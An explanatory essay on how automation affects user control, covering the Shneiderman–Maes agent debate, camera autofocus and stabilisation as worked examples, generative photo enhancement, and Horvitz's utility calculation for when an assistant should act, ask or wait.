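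The most advanced design also includes a hospital control center, where staff monitor hundreds of devices, deal with failures and review the records. This human control probably makes the device safer, but the patient doesn't have it. Shneiderman's axis adds together what patients, nurses and engineers can do, so a tool could score high on human control while its user decides almost nothing. He similarly expects drivers to need less control as cars improve, while regional centers modelled on air traffic control supervise thousands of vehicles at a time.

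### Shneiderman against Maes, 1997

Long before he drew his two axes, Shneiderman debated much the same issues with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Direct manipulation was Shneiderman's name for software in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once, and can reverse it. Maes wanted software agents, programs that learn users' habits and act for them while they do something else.

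Shneiderman showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, placed by age and by how many days officials had taken to settle on a treatment plan. The rule was 25 days, and the chart clearly showed that many cases had taken far longer. Some odd lines looked like a bug until he clicked on them and found that they came from drug arrests in one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. He argued that people who see the whole picture feel in control and are then willing to take responsibility for their decisions.

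Maes replied that charts could no longer show everything users had to deal with. Users had put the files on their old computers themselves, whereas the web changed constantly and had no order to display. Most new users had no training, and everybody had more to keep track of, so she argued that overloaded people would at some point have to delegate. Her laboratory's Kasbah project let people create agents that bought and sold second-hand goods for them. A student could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and keep the price high until near the deadline. The agent then handled the haggling.

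Maes said there were some tasks she didn't want to do at all. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would leave the repair to a mechanic. She didn't know exactly how the mechanic would do it, and she was happy to give up control over the details as long as the repair was more or less right and saved her time.

The mechanic example also shows where delegation goes wrong. An owner can tell whether the engine runs, but she can't easily tell whether the mechanic fitted cheap brake pads, which would matter a lot to her. The Kasbah seller is in a better position, since a price floor and a deadline cover nearly everything that could matter in selling an old CD.

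Both debaters made concessions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": software could adapt below the surface, as a car engine adjusts to temperature, if the user could still predict what it would do. Maes said that users must understand an agent, be able to bypass it, and never feel out of control. She attributed part of the disagreement to the problems they had chosen, since his users were professionals with well-ordered data, while hers were casual web users for whom a wrong suggestion did little harm. They never agreed on how calling software an "agent" affects responsibility. He thought the language of intelligent, autonomous agents let programmers and operators avoid responsibility, while she thought people should answer for their agents but saw nothing special about agents in this respect.

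*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) calls the debate canonical and sees the same dream returning in today's AI agents, which thousands of start-ups and large companies now advertise. In 2025, the conference series that hosted the first debate held a workshop on combining agents with direct manipulation (Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu, 2025, *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*). One of the organisers, Henry Lieberman, had built one of the agents that Maes described in 1997.

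### Is the user only a supervisor?

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, object that Shneiderman's framework mostly turns the person into a supervisor. People are bad at supervising because they get bored, tired and distracted, and they lose the skills they would need in an emergency. When a highly automated car signals its driver to take over, the driver has a few seconds to look up, work out what is going on and carry out the right manoeuvre.

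HFES's *Book Review* (2022) describes the goal of Shneiderman's framework as the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. In *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen describes a related arrangement in which the user states a goal and supervises while the system picks the subgoals, schedules the actions and handles the exceptions. Shneiderman lists vigilance and fading skills among the difficult questions that remain.

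The objection is strong against self-driving cars that need a human backup. It doesn't apply to many of Shneiderman's other examples, such as elevators, which nobody supervises. A user has to supervise a machine only when expected to catch its failures. Shneiderman also points out that people and machines can control the same thing on different timescales. During a flight, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, and controllers and airline managers change speeds or flight plans hour by hour. The pilot controls the flight without having to watch each engine adjustment.

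Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also think that delegating to a machine differs in kind from using a tool. An ordinary typewriter affects how an author writes, but she never feels that it is writing her book. An autonomous typewriter would produce its own text. She could rework that text until it felt like hers, but "editing is not writing", and she might not feel responsible for the result. They cite a study of drivers who used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The drivers found the system supportive, but the car felt less like a part of them and driving felt less meaningful.

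Better alarms or training would not make up for what an author loses when a tool writes for her, but how much she loses depends on what she wanted from the task. If she loves writing, she loses the thing she cares about. A building manager who needs a notice about parking loses nothing he values, and once he has read it and put it up, he is as responsible for it as if he had typed it. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl could answer that he took no part in writing the notice, but that is equally true when a human assistant writes it, and managers have long signed such notices.

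Their last complaint is that giving people control inherently conflicts with automation, which largely controls itself. They argue that having the machine explain itself wouldn't resolve this, because a running explanation of everything would overload the user and produce only "pseudo-accountability". They would rather develop partly social ways of dealing with machines, without making the machines humanlike, though they admit that this is largely unexplored. The conflict seems less general than they suggest, since a household with a thermostat, for instance, needs no running explanation to stay in control.

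Researchers still disagree about the related question of whether a computer can be a teammate. Shneiderman says it can't. Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots and wrote the review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, disagrees with him because some jobs need a machine that can do physical things that people can't. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, treats AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided that people keep the leading role and the ultimate authority. That condition leaves little disagreement about control, because a surgeon who understands what a robot is doing and can stop it has the same control over it whether she calls it an instrument or a colleague.

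### What does an elevator passenger control?

An elevator passenger presses a button to go up or down, and the button lights up. A display shows where the elevator is. Inside, the passenger picks a floor. Software decides nearly everything else, including where empty cars wait at different times of day, and keeps the doors from opening between floors. The passenger can't choose the speed or the order of the stops. Going by the number of decisions, the passenger has very little control, but hardly anybody feels overruled, because the floor is usually the only thing they care about and the lights show that the elevator has registered their choice.

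Shneiderman seems ambivalent about the elevator example. He places the elevator among the tools with high control, but he also uses elevator shafts to illustrate standardised settings where computers can take over more. He also mentions override controls, but they are for firefighters and moving crews, so passengers lack some of the control he credits to the elevator.

The passenger's contentment is also easily lost. If the building moves the floor buttons into the lobby so that software can group people by destination, rides get shorter and everyone still chooses a floor. But a woman who never cared about changing floors on the way up now has no button to press when another passenger frightens her and she wants to get out early.

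### How high is high?

Shneiderman acknowledges that his diagram has no units, and he names objective, task-specific measures of control and autonomy as an important direction for research. Without them, people who accept the framework place the same tool in different corners. Shneiderman says spell checking preserves user control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell checker at low automation and low control. Shneiderman cites surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control, while Taylor's review uses a surgical robot as an example of high control and low automation. Liu and Xu call the whole corner with high automation and low control problematic, although Shneiderman deliberately put the airbag there.

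The claim that a tool can score high on both axes is hard to test, and any company can make it about its own product. The book offers a scale, but it rates trustworthiness, and Killoran and Park doubt its usefulness because it relies on subjective items such as "fairness was tested". They worry that it could become a superficial way to justify a system that nobody has tested properly. The ten levels have faults, but they let an outsider check whether the computer waits for approval.

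### The decisions that the user cares about

Shneiderman's claim is easier to defend and check if we ask which decisions the machine takes over. Users can keep a high degree of control when the machine makes decisions they don't care to make, but they lose control when it makes decisions they do care about. Maes's mechanic and Shneiderman's self-adjusting engine both fit this version of the claim, as does Shneiderman's later advice to set the degree of control task by task. In driving, he would automate parking heavily, leave the route and speed mostly to the driver, and require full human control around emergency vehicles, because the police may be directing traffic by hand.

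A tool's level of automation doesn't by itself determine how much control the user has. In a task of twenty decisions, automation can be measured as the share of decisions that the machine makes, and control as the share that the user makes or can change, weighted by how much the user cares about each one. If the machine makes nineteen decisions that the user doesn't care about, automation is at 95 percent and control is still complete. If the machine makes only the one decision that the user cares about, and the user can't change it, automation is at 5 percent and control is at zero. When all twenty decisions matter equally and the user can't change what the machine does, more automation does mean less control, because the two shares always add up to 100 percent.

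The same automation can affect two people's control differently, because people differ in how much each decision matters to them. If a navigation app stops offering a choice of routes and picks the fastest one, a commuter who wants to be at work by nine loses nothing. But it ruins the trip for a tourist who came to see the coast, unless she can still drag the route back to the sea.

They also change with circumstances, as the woman in the elevator found out. A pilot has no reason to think about stall-prevention software until it pushes the nose down. So even if users don't mind the machine making a decision today, they need to know that it is making it. The 737 MAX pilots didn't know. Users also need a way to take the decision back quickly enough.

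This version of the claim is also easy to abuse. If control only required that people not mind, a company could raise its control score by wearing its users down until they accepted every default. The weights should be those that users would give if they knew their options. The recruiter who sees five of five hundred applications may be content, but she doesn't know whom the software rejected.

Designers can't tell how much each decision matters to people just by watching what they hand over. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, describe an experiment with a simulated crane in which people could continue with automation or by hand. Their choice depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy the job was to do themselves. Someone may therefore hand over a decision that matters a lot to them because making it by hand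 is tiresome. The textbook also reports a study of home automation, in which people found their lighting controls, motion detectors and multi-room sound systems inflexible and hard to manage. They may have been able to change every setting, but many of them probably lived with whatever the installer had chosen.

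## How do autofocus and stabilisation leave the photographer in charge?

Shneiderman puts the digital camera in the corner of his diagram where automation and user control are both high. Taking a photograph involves few enough decisions that we can check this placement by going through them one at a time.

Suppose Ines is taking a portrait of her brother Tom in the garden at dusk. He is three metres away, just behind a flowering bush.

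### Who decides what

Ines chooses the subject, where to stand, how much of the garden to include and when to press the button. Shneiderman thinks users are usually happy to let the camera handle the aperture, colour balance, focus and hand shake. The screen shows Ines roughly the picture she would get, and the preview changes as she moves or zooms.

| Step | Who decides if Ines changes no settings | How she can step in |
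|---|---|---|
| Subject and framing | Ines | She moves or zooms. |
| Exposure | Camera | She makes the picture brighter or darker, or picks another exposure mode. |
| What to focus on | Camera | She taps the screen or moves the focus point. |
| Setting the lens to that distance | Camera | She turns the focus ring by hand. |
| Moment | Ines | She takes another picture. |
| Steadying the image | Camera | She switches it off or changes its mode. |
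| Colour and processing | Camera | She applies a filter, edits the picture, or saves the unprocessed data. |
| Keeping and sharing | Ines | She deletes the picture or sends it. |

Exposure, the amount of light that goes into the picture, depends on how long the shutter stays open and how wide the opening in the lens (the aperture) is. The camera can also amplify a weak signal. But a long shutter time blurs anything that moves, a wide aperture leaves less of the scene sharp in front of and behind the subject, and strong amplification makes the picture grainy.

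Exposure modes divide these choices between the photographer and the camera. In program mode the camera sets both the exposure time and the aperture. In shutter priority the photographer sets the time and the camera picks an aperture to match, while aperture priority does the reverse. In manual mode the photographer sets both. The 2015 Pentax K-3 II also has a mode in which the photographer sets both and the camera adjusts only the amplification. A football photographer can therefore set the exposure time, which matters most to him, and leave the rest to the camera. Shneiderman's remark about aperture fits holiday snaps better than portraits, because portrait photographers often choose a wide aperture to blur the background.

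The camera also needs a target for how bright the scene should look. A simple light meter targets a medium grey, so a snowy field comes out dull. The photographer can correct this with exposure compensation, a dial or slider that makes the picture brighter or darker than the camera's choice, while everything else stays automatic.

### Finding the focus

To focus, a camera moves glass in the lens until light from objects at one distance forms sharp points on the sensor. A 1978 Polaroid camera measured that distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. It couldn't focus on a garden through a window, because the sound bounced off the glass. Most cameras now analyse the incoming image instead, in one of two ways.

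Contrast detection works because neighbouring pixels differ most when an edge is sharp. The camera moves the lens a little, measures the contrast, and continues as long as the contrast rises. Once it starts to fall, the lens has passed the best position, and the camera moves the lens back. The method is accurate but slow, because a single measurement does not show which way to move the lens, or how far.

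Phase detection compares light passing through opposite sides of the lens. The two views coincide when the subject is in focus and are shifted when it isn't. The direction of the shift shows which way to move the lens, and its size shows how far, so the lens can move almost straight to the point of focus. Canon's *Everything you wanted to know about autofocus (AF)* describes sensors in which every pixel has two light-detecting halves, so the camera can take this measurement anywhere in the picture. Other cameras use phase detection to bring the lens close to focus and contrast detection to make the final adjustment.

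Both methods work out how to make one particular spot in the picture sharp. There is a correct focus setting for that spot, and Ines would want it too. She gives up almost nothing by letting a motor turn the lens, unless she enjoys doing it herself.

### Choosing what to focus on

The camera also needs a spot to focus on, and Ines may well disagree with its choice. In Canon's one-point mode the photographer chooses the spot, while in automatic selection the camera does. When the area it can choose from is large, the camera favours objects that are close and near the centre. Canon warns that it may therefore focus on a nearby branch when the photographer wanted the landscape behind. Shneiderman describes the same mistake with a person standing just behind a bush, as Tom is.

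If this happens to Ines, the focusing has worked and the petals are sharp. How badly this spoils the portrait depends on the aperture. Suppose her 50 mm lens is set to f/1.8, an opening about 28 mm wide, and the camera focuses on the bush at 2.5 metres. Each point on Tom's face then spreads into a disc. The disc's width is the opening (28 mm) multiplied by the gap between Tom and the bush as a share of Tom's distance (0.5/3), and by the focal length divided by the difference between the bush's distance and the focal length (50/2,450). This comes to about 94 micrometres, or nearly 16 pixels if each pixel is 6 micrometres wide. At f/8 the opening is about 6 mm and the blur is only 3 or 4 pixels. A typical phone has an even smaller opening and a much shorter lens, so the same mistake blurs the face by only a pixel or two.

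Newer cameras are better at choosing where to focus because they recognise what is in the picture. Canon trained a neural network on millions of images until it could find the heads of skiers in goggles and upside-down gymnasts. The camera focuses on a person's eye if it can, and otherwise on the face, the head or the body, in that order. Sony's *AI-driven autofocus* says that every new Alpha camera since October 2022 has had a processor dedicated to this kind of work. Sony's *AI-driven performance* adds that the software has learned human postures, so it can follow someone who is facing away, and claims a roughly 60 percent improvement in recognising human eyes. Sony's *Capture your best friend at his best* says that eye detection works reliably on animals even when bushes or someone's hands are partly in the way. These are the manufacturers' own claims, but cameras like these would probably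 have found Tom.

But Ines might want the flowers sharp, with Tom as a soft shape behind them. A camera that looks for faces would then make the opposite mistake and focus on Tom, and the better it is at finding eyes, the more reliably it would do so. The scene is the same in both cases, so no amount of training on photographs can teach the camera which picture she wants.

The photographer has to tell the camera what to focus on, and Canon's menus offer several ways to do so. She can set the camera to look for people, animals, vehicles or nothing in particular. If she chooses animals, it will look for an animal even when there is a person in the frame. On some models she can register faces in order of importance, which is useful at a wedding.

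These instructions can conflict. Canon's Action Priority mode, for football, basketball and volleyball, recognises actions such as a header or a save and moves the focus to the player performing them, even if the camera is following someone the photographer registered. According to Canon's *Meet EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II*, the photographer can choose between three levels of sensitivity for this switching. The mode suits a newspaper photographer who wants the goal. A father who has registered his daughter's face wants the focus to stay on her even while another child is scoring, so he should leave the mode off. He can at least see the focus frame jump to the wrong child, whereas the recruiter with her five applications can't see when her tool makes a mistake.

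### Tapping, locking and overriding

Ines can correct the bush mistake in about a second by touching Tom on the screen. If her camera has a two-stage shutter button, she can also use focus lock by putting the focus point on Tom, pressing the button halfway, and holding it there while she frames the picture. This keeps the focus at Tom's distance. Or she can switch the lens to manual and turn the ring herself. Focus peaking can help by highlighting the sharp edges on the screen, but she still decides where to focus and turns the ring.

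In the mode for still subjects, Canon's cameras also turn the focus point green when they have found focus and orange when they haven't, and they won't take a picture until the subject is in focus. The mode for moving subjects allows blurred pictures. Preventing blurred pictures is usually helpful, but a parent would rather have a blurred photograph of a child's first steps than none. Photographers can decide whether to allow blurred pictures by choosing the mode, provided they know about the difference.

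Shneiderman says that "knowledgeable users" can touch the desired focus point, so this control depends on what users know. The Next Web (2022) reports that people who favour less human control object that few users will ever learn the controls or bother with them. Shneiderman answers that good interface design can deal with this. Touch focus gives him some support, because tapping the subject is about as easy as a control can be. But Canon's more advanced cameras have also had up to six numbered presets for how the focus follows a moving subject, including one for subjects that change speed and another for those that move erratically. On the EOS R5 Mark II, Canon replaced these with a choice between automatic and manual, so it may have found the objection partly right.

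On a few Canon models the photographer can choose the focus area by looking at it. Infrared lights in the viewfinder track the eye, and the camera takes over once the photographer has picked a subject. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tested Canon's ingenious eye-control AF* likes manual focus but finds it impractical most of the time. He loved this system more than any other autofocus and felt "at one with the camera", whereas the drivers with adaptive cruise control felt that the car had become less a part of them. One enthusiastic reviewer isn't strong evidence, but the difference makes sense, because the cruise control took over something the drivers had been doing, while the eye tracking gave the reviewer a faster way to choose the focus area himself.

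### Taking out the shake

It is getting dark, so the camera needs a long exposure, and Ines's hands aren't perfectly steady. In image stabilisation, small gyroscopes measure how fast the camera is rotating. A processor works out how far the image is about to move across the sensor, and electromagnets shift a piece of glass in the lens to cancel the movement. Other designs move the sensor instead, which works with almost any lens and, unlike moving the glass, can correct a twist of the camera. Lens stabilisation usually works better with long telephoto lenses, where the image moves too far for the sensor to follow.

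For small movements, the blur on the sensor is the focal length times the angular speed times the exposure time, with the angular speed in radians per second. Suppose Ines has a 50 mm lens, her hands turn the camera at 1 degree per second (0.0175 radians per second), and the exposure lasts a tenth of a second. Then the blur is

50 mm × 0.0175 × 0.1 = 0.087 mm,

which is 87 micrometres, or about 15 pixels of 6 micrometres. That is nearly as bad as focusing on the bush. Photographers measure changes in exposure in stops, each of which is a factor of two, so a stabiliser that provides four stops of correction reduces the blur by a factor of 16. That leaves about 5.5 micrometres, or just under one pixel. Without the stabiliser, Ines would need an exposure of 1/160 of a second to get the same sharpness, and would have only a sixteenth of the light.

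The same formula explains the old rule of thumb that a handheld exposure, in seconds, should be shorter than one divided by the focal length in millimetres. When the camera turns at 1 degree per second, a 50 mm lens at 1/50 of a second and a 200 mm lens at 1/200 both give a blur of 17 micrometres, or 3 pixels, and the rule allows the same blur for any other lens. The rule dates from the film era, and a 3-pixel blur is hard to see in a small print but easy to see when someone enlarges the picture on a screen.

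Ines loses no decision she cares about here, since her trembling was never a choice, and she can now take the portrait at dusk without a tripod or a flash. This seems to be the clearest case of more automation giving the user more control.

But the stabiliser doesn't correct for Tom's own movement. If he walks across the garden at 5 km/h, he covers 14 cm in a tenth of a second. At three metres, that is about 2.4 mm on the sensor, or some 400 pixels. A camera that always used the longest exposure its stabiliser allowed would keep the garden sharp but blur her brother. She may need to ask him to stand still, or choose a shorter exposure and accept some grain.

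### Shake or intention?

Suppose Tom now rides past on his bicycle, and Ines wants to show how fast he is going. She can pan, swinging the camera to follow him during the exposure so that he comes out fairly sharp and the background turns into streaks. If she turns at 20 degrees per second during a 1/30-second exposure, the background moves 0.58 mm on the sensor, or about 97 pixels, and she wants all of that blur.

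When a photographer swings the camera to pan, the stabiliser's gyroscopes register only a larger rotation, and trying to cancel it would work against her. Many lenses therefore have a second mode for panning that corrects only the up-and-down shake and leaves the sideways movement alone. On some lenses the photographer selects this mode with a switch, while others detect the swing and change over automatically. Automatic detection should work well for a fast, steady swing, but a slow one is harder to detect because it looks much like a drifting hand.

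The intended movement can be unclear in other situations too. Some Nikon lenses have an "active" mode for photographing from a car or a boat, which can give worse results when the photographer is standing on firm ground. Most manufacturers advise switching stabilisation off on a tripod, although many newer lenses detect the lack of vibration and switch it off themselves. Gyroscopes also measure the Earth's rotation, so a stabiliser that cancelled all the rotation they measured would hold the camera still relative to the stars while the garden turned with the Earth. The image of the garden would shift by a pixel after a little under two seconds with Ines's lens, and much sooner with a long telephoto lens.

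In all these cases the camera measures the movement very accurately but has no information about what the photographer wants to keep still. A two-position switch is enough to supply it.

### Cameras that choose the moment

Ines chose when to press the button, but some cameras have automated that choice too. The Narrative Clip, a small wearable camera, took a picture every 30 seconds. The Autographer (2013) used readings from five sensors to time its shots, and could take up to 2,000 pictures a day. Google Clips went on sale in January 2018 for $249. The owner clipped it to something or put it on a shelf, and it recorded short silent videos whenever its machine-learning software classified a scene as interesting. The software learned to recognise the faces that appeared often and favoured them.

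Owners of Google Clips still had some control. They chose where to put the camera, a light showed that it was scanning for scenes, and they could review the clips afterwards and keep the ones they liked. They could also press a button to record by hand. The idea was attractive because parents who are filming their children are not playing with them. But The Verge's reviewer tried it for two weeks and found that it hadn't captured anything special, and Google withdrew it in October 2019.

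Weak sales and privacy worries may have mattered as much as any loss of control. Even so, the owner's control had an obvious gap, because they could reject a bad clip but couldn't recover a moment the camera had ignored, and might not know there had been one. The Narrative Clip was much less sophisticated, but its owner knew what it would miss.

Shneiderman's book begins with a similar contrast between the camera and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, according to ZDNET's *Human-Centered AI, book review*. The Roomba has a couple of buttons and cleans the carpet without user input, while the digital camera makes amateurs far better photographers and still gives them many choices. In his lecture slides, Shneiderman calls camera controls "supertools" and classes the Roomba as an "active appliance", along with dishwashers and coffee makers.

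The contrast describes the two designs fairly, but it doesn't show that the Roomba's owner lacks control. Most people want a clean floor and don't care which corner the robot cleans first, so they lose very little by letting it choose the route. They do care that it avoids things like the dog's water bowl or a half-finished jigsaw on the carpet, and newer robots let them mark areas to avoid on a map. The Roomba's approach failed in Google Clips because choosing the moment is a large part of what people want from photography.

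### Pictures of things the sensor didn't record

Ines's phone may also change what is in the picture. When the photographer presses the button, most phones combine several exposures to reduce grain and keep detail in both the bright and dark parts. Few people object to this, but in March 2023 many objected to Samsung's pictures of the moon.

A Reddit user shrank a photograph of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it until the craters disappeared. The user displayed it on a monitor in a dark room and photographed it from across the room with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The resulting photo showed craters. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and uses a neural network to enhance the detail, and that users can switch the feature off.

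Samsung's phone failed the test we applied to Dana's email program, because it added craters that were missing from the picture on the monitor. In Samsung's defence, the moon always shows us nearly the same face, so the added craters were roughly where they should be, and most people who photograph the moon with a phone want it to look like the moon. But if an asteroid left a new crater tomorrow, the phone might well leave it out.

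Shneiderman approvingly quotes a line from IBM's design guidelines, "imperceptible AI is not ethical AI". Taken literally, that would make image stabilisation unethical, since it works best when nobody notices it. A stabiliser helps the sensor record what is in front of the lens, whereas Samsung's software added what it had learned from other pictures. Owners who only wanted a pretty moon lost nothing, but those who wanted a record of what they saw that night didn't get one, and couldn't have known that from the picture.

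More recent phones have moved further in this direction. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, uses a generative model at very high zoom to fill in detail that the lens can't resolve. As safeguards, the phone doesn't apply the model to people, saves an ordinary version alongside the enhanced one, and records in the file that AI altered it. On the Pixel 8, released in 2023, the Best Take feature let the user swap in a better expression for each person in a group portrait, using other pictures taken at nearly the same time. The Pixel 10 can do this automatically. The result may show five people smiling together who never all smiled at once, and with the automatic version the user might not find out.

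Some photographers wanted less of this processing. In 2024 the makers of Halide, a camera app for the iPhone, added a mode called Process Zero, which uses a single exposure and no AI. Adobe's Project Indigo (2025) still combines many exposures, but it offers full manual controls and aims for a more natural look. Process Zero pictures taken in dim light come out much grainier. The mode is also a rather crude way to give control back, because it removes all the processing at once. Ines might want grain reduction without invented detail, and Process Zero doesn't offer that choice.

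### How far does the comparison reach?

In the garden, Ines knows she wants a nice picture of Tom before she picks up the camera. The screen shows her what she is about to get. If the focus is on the bush, she can see that and easily fix it with a tap or another picture. Shneiderman argues that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they, not the machines, are responsible. Ines can anticipate what the camera will do without understanding phase detection.

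Designers of other AI systems could, to some extent, leave users in control by copying the camera. A draft that waits for its author's approval works much like a preview. Shneiderman's design principles, which include a continuous display of the objects of interest and quick actions that the user can reverse, fit a text editor as well as a camera. But he chose positive examples, and he says that many real designs are flawed.

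The comparison is weaker for software that writes. Ines can point at what she wants with one finger, but the author of a report often finds out what she wants to say by writing it, and a tool that supplies the paragraphs may decide that for her before she has thought about it. Mistakes are also harder to see, because a wrong date in a fluent paragraph looks exactly like a right one, while Ines can spot a blurred face at a glance or by magnifying the picture. The author has to look the date up, and checking every claim in a long report may take as long as writing it.

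The comparison with a camera gets even weaker when the software acts. Ines can delete a bad photograph and lose nothing, but once the agency has relied on her program's acceptance of a job, Dana can't take it back. She also can't preview how the agency will react. The difference depends partly on circumstances, since a photographer can't retake the kiss at a wedding either. Wedding photographers therefore take many pictures and often bring a second camera, but someone using a program that sends emails can't send ten versions and keep the best.

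The moon pictures suggest that the difference depends more on what the software does than on whether it is in a camera. When the camera only focused and steadied, its mistakes showed as blur, but once it began to generate detail, they looked like good photographs. The phone's owner was then in much the same position as the author with the wrong date.

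## When should an AI assistant act, ask or leave the choice to the user?

When Ines's camera focuses on the bush, she can correct it with one tap. An assistant that books a flight or answers a client based on a wrong guess can cause more trouble than it saves, but one that never guesses leaves its user to do all the work. Designers therefore have to decide how likely a guess must be to be correct before the software acts on it, and what the software should do when the guess is less likely than that.

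In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz treated the decision to act, ask or leave the choice to the user as a calculation. He was writing two years after the debates between Shneiderman and Maes, and he thought that research on agents and research on direct manipulation had become too separate. In the mixed-initiative systems he proposed, either the person or the software can take the next step, and both work toward the person's goal. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents the paper to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

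### A scheduling assistant that could ask

Horvitz tried out his ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment, using a classifier that Horvitz's team had initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

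LookOut filled in a calendar entry by looking for a date and time in the message, and worked out what "tomorrow" meant from the day the sender had written it. The user could then correct the entry and save it, or close it. If LookOut found no particular day, it opened the most likely week instead. Horvitz thought a vague but correct answer was better than a precise guess that the user would have to undo.

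Users could also put LookOut in a manual mode, where it acted only when they clicked its icon. In this mode, they could choose to have a red tick appear whenever LookOut would have acted by itself, and they could point at the icon to read what it would have done.

Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler. In its most elaborate mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted help and accepted answers such as "sure" and "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the estimated probability that the user wanted help was higher, or when it detected a "hmmm".

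Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before turning to their calendars. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. But he reports no comparison of people scheduling with and without LookOut, and the case for the design rests mainly on his reasoning.

### Working out when to ask

Suppose a client writes to Dana, "Could we talk on Thursday at three?", and her program can enter the call in her calendar. It can act, ask her first, or leave the choice to her. The probability that she wants the entry is *p*. Horvitz assigns a value, which economists call a utility, to each combination of what the software does and what the user wants. His scale runs from 0 to 1, but one from 0 to 100 is easier to read.

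| | Dana wants the entry | Dana doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts | 100 | 0 |
| The program asks | 85 | 80 |
| The program waits | 40 | 100 |

If a user wants a calendar entry, answering the assistant's question takes her a few seconds, but if the assistant waits, she has to make the entry herself and may forget. If she doesn't want the entry, waiting is ideal, a question is a small nuisance, and an entry she never asked for clutters her calendar.

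The expected value of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each case is:

- acting: 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 100*p*
- asking: 85*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 + 5*p*
- waiting: 40*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 60*p*

At *p* = 0.2, waiting has an expected value of 88, asking 81 and acting only 20. At 0.6, asking is best with 83, and at 0.9 acting is best with 90. The best option changes where two expected values are equal. Waiting and asking are equal when 100 − 60*p* = 80 + 5*p*, so *p* = 20/65, or about 0.31. Asking and acting are equal when 80 + 5*p* = 100*p*, so *p* = 80/95, or about 0.84. The program should therefore wait below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.84, and act above 0.84.

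The second threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the convenience of not being asked. By acting instead of asking, the program gains 15 points if Dana wants the entry and loses 80 if she doesn't. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, 80/(80 + 15).

Now suppose the program is about to accept a translation job, and an unwanted acceptance is worth −400 because Dana can't take it back. Acting instead of asking still gains 15 points if she wants the job but now loses 480 if she doesn't. The program should therefore accept without asking only if the probability that she wants the job is above 480/495, or about 0.97. This threshold is higher than before even if the program's estimate of what she wants is just as good.

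Horvitz points out that the values also change with circumstances. If Dana is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window bothers her more, so the threshold for opening one should rise. The threshold should fall if she is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse for her. It should also fall if she has a bigger screen, because the window covers less of her work.

LookOut came with defaults, but Horvitz let users change the values or set the two thresholds directly. The choice of values matters more for user control than the formula does, because whoever makes it decides how often the software acts without asking. A company that wants its assistant to look effortless could give mistakes little weight, and its users would see only an assistant that seldom bothers them.

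### What the arithmetic leaves out

The thresholds are only as good as the estimate of *p*. An estimate is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the cases given a probability of 90 percent turn out as predicted. Suppose the program gives Dana's calendar entries a probability of 0.9 but she wants only 70 percent of them. The program acts, because 0.9 is above the threshold, and gets an average of 70 points where asking would have earned 83.5. The loss is bigger for the translation jobs. If the program's estimate is 0.98 and the true figure is 0.9, it accepts jobs for an average of 50 points where asking would have earned 84.5.

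An estimate can also be well calibrated on average but badly wrong in a particular case. Dana's program could reasonably predict a yes to the agency's next request, but not to a request for forty pages overnight. Software that estimates *p* from the user's habits is least reliable when something unusual happens, which is often when the user would most want to be asked.

Questions also bother people more as they accumulate, but the formula treats each one as if it were the first. Suppose they irritate Dana so much that asking loses another 21 points whether or not she wants the entry. Then asking is never the best option, and the program should act above a probability of 0.625 and wait below it. For the translation jobs, asking would have to lose about 38 more points before this happened. More interruptions are justified there, which is a good reason to ask her less about the calendar.

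Worse, people who get many questions may stop reading them. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. Suppose Dana lets half of the unwanted jobs through by clicking "yes" without reading. A question about an unwanted job is then worth an average of −160, halfway between 80 and −400, and asking is the best option only at probabilities between about 0.85 and 0.94. Over most of the range where the program used to ask, it should now leave the request for her to handle. The approval prompts that coding agents show before they act have the same weakness.

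The formula also leaves out a person's wish to decide for its own sake, unless somebody includes it in the values. Suppose the program is 99 percent sure that Dana will choose her friend's book of poems over the dull manual. With the first set of values, it should accept the poems without asking. But if making the choice herself matters to her, a correct guess by the program might be worth only 50 to her, and asking is then better than acting at every probability. The program can't learn this from her past choices, so she needs a way to tell it.

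Horvitz's calculation also gives other people no weight of their own. It defines the best action by its expected value for the user, so the agency that relies on Dana's acceptance counts only as far as it matters to her. The calculation also covers a single goal that she either has or doesn't have. A request such as "sort out my trip to London" involves dozens of choices, and the software may not know which of them she cares about.

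### Controls that make mistakes cheaper

Designers can improve the results with better estimates, but also by making mistakes easier to see, reverse or avoid, which changes the values of the outcomes. Horvitz's twelve principles include limiting the harm from poor guesses and letting people start, stop, reject and refine the service easily. Designers can do this mainly through six features.

| Feature | What the user can do | When it fails |
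|---|---|---|
| Preview | See the result before it takes effect | The result is too long or too technical to check |
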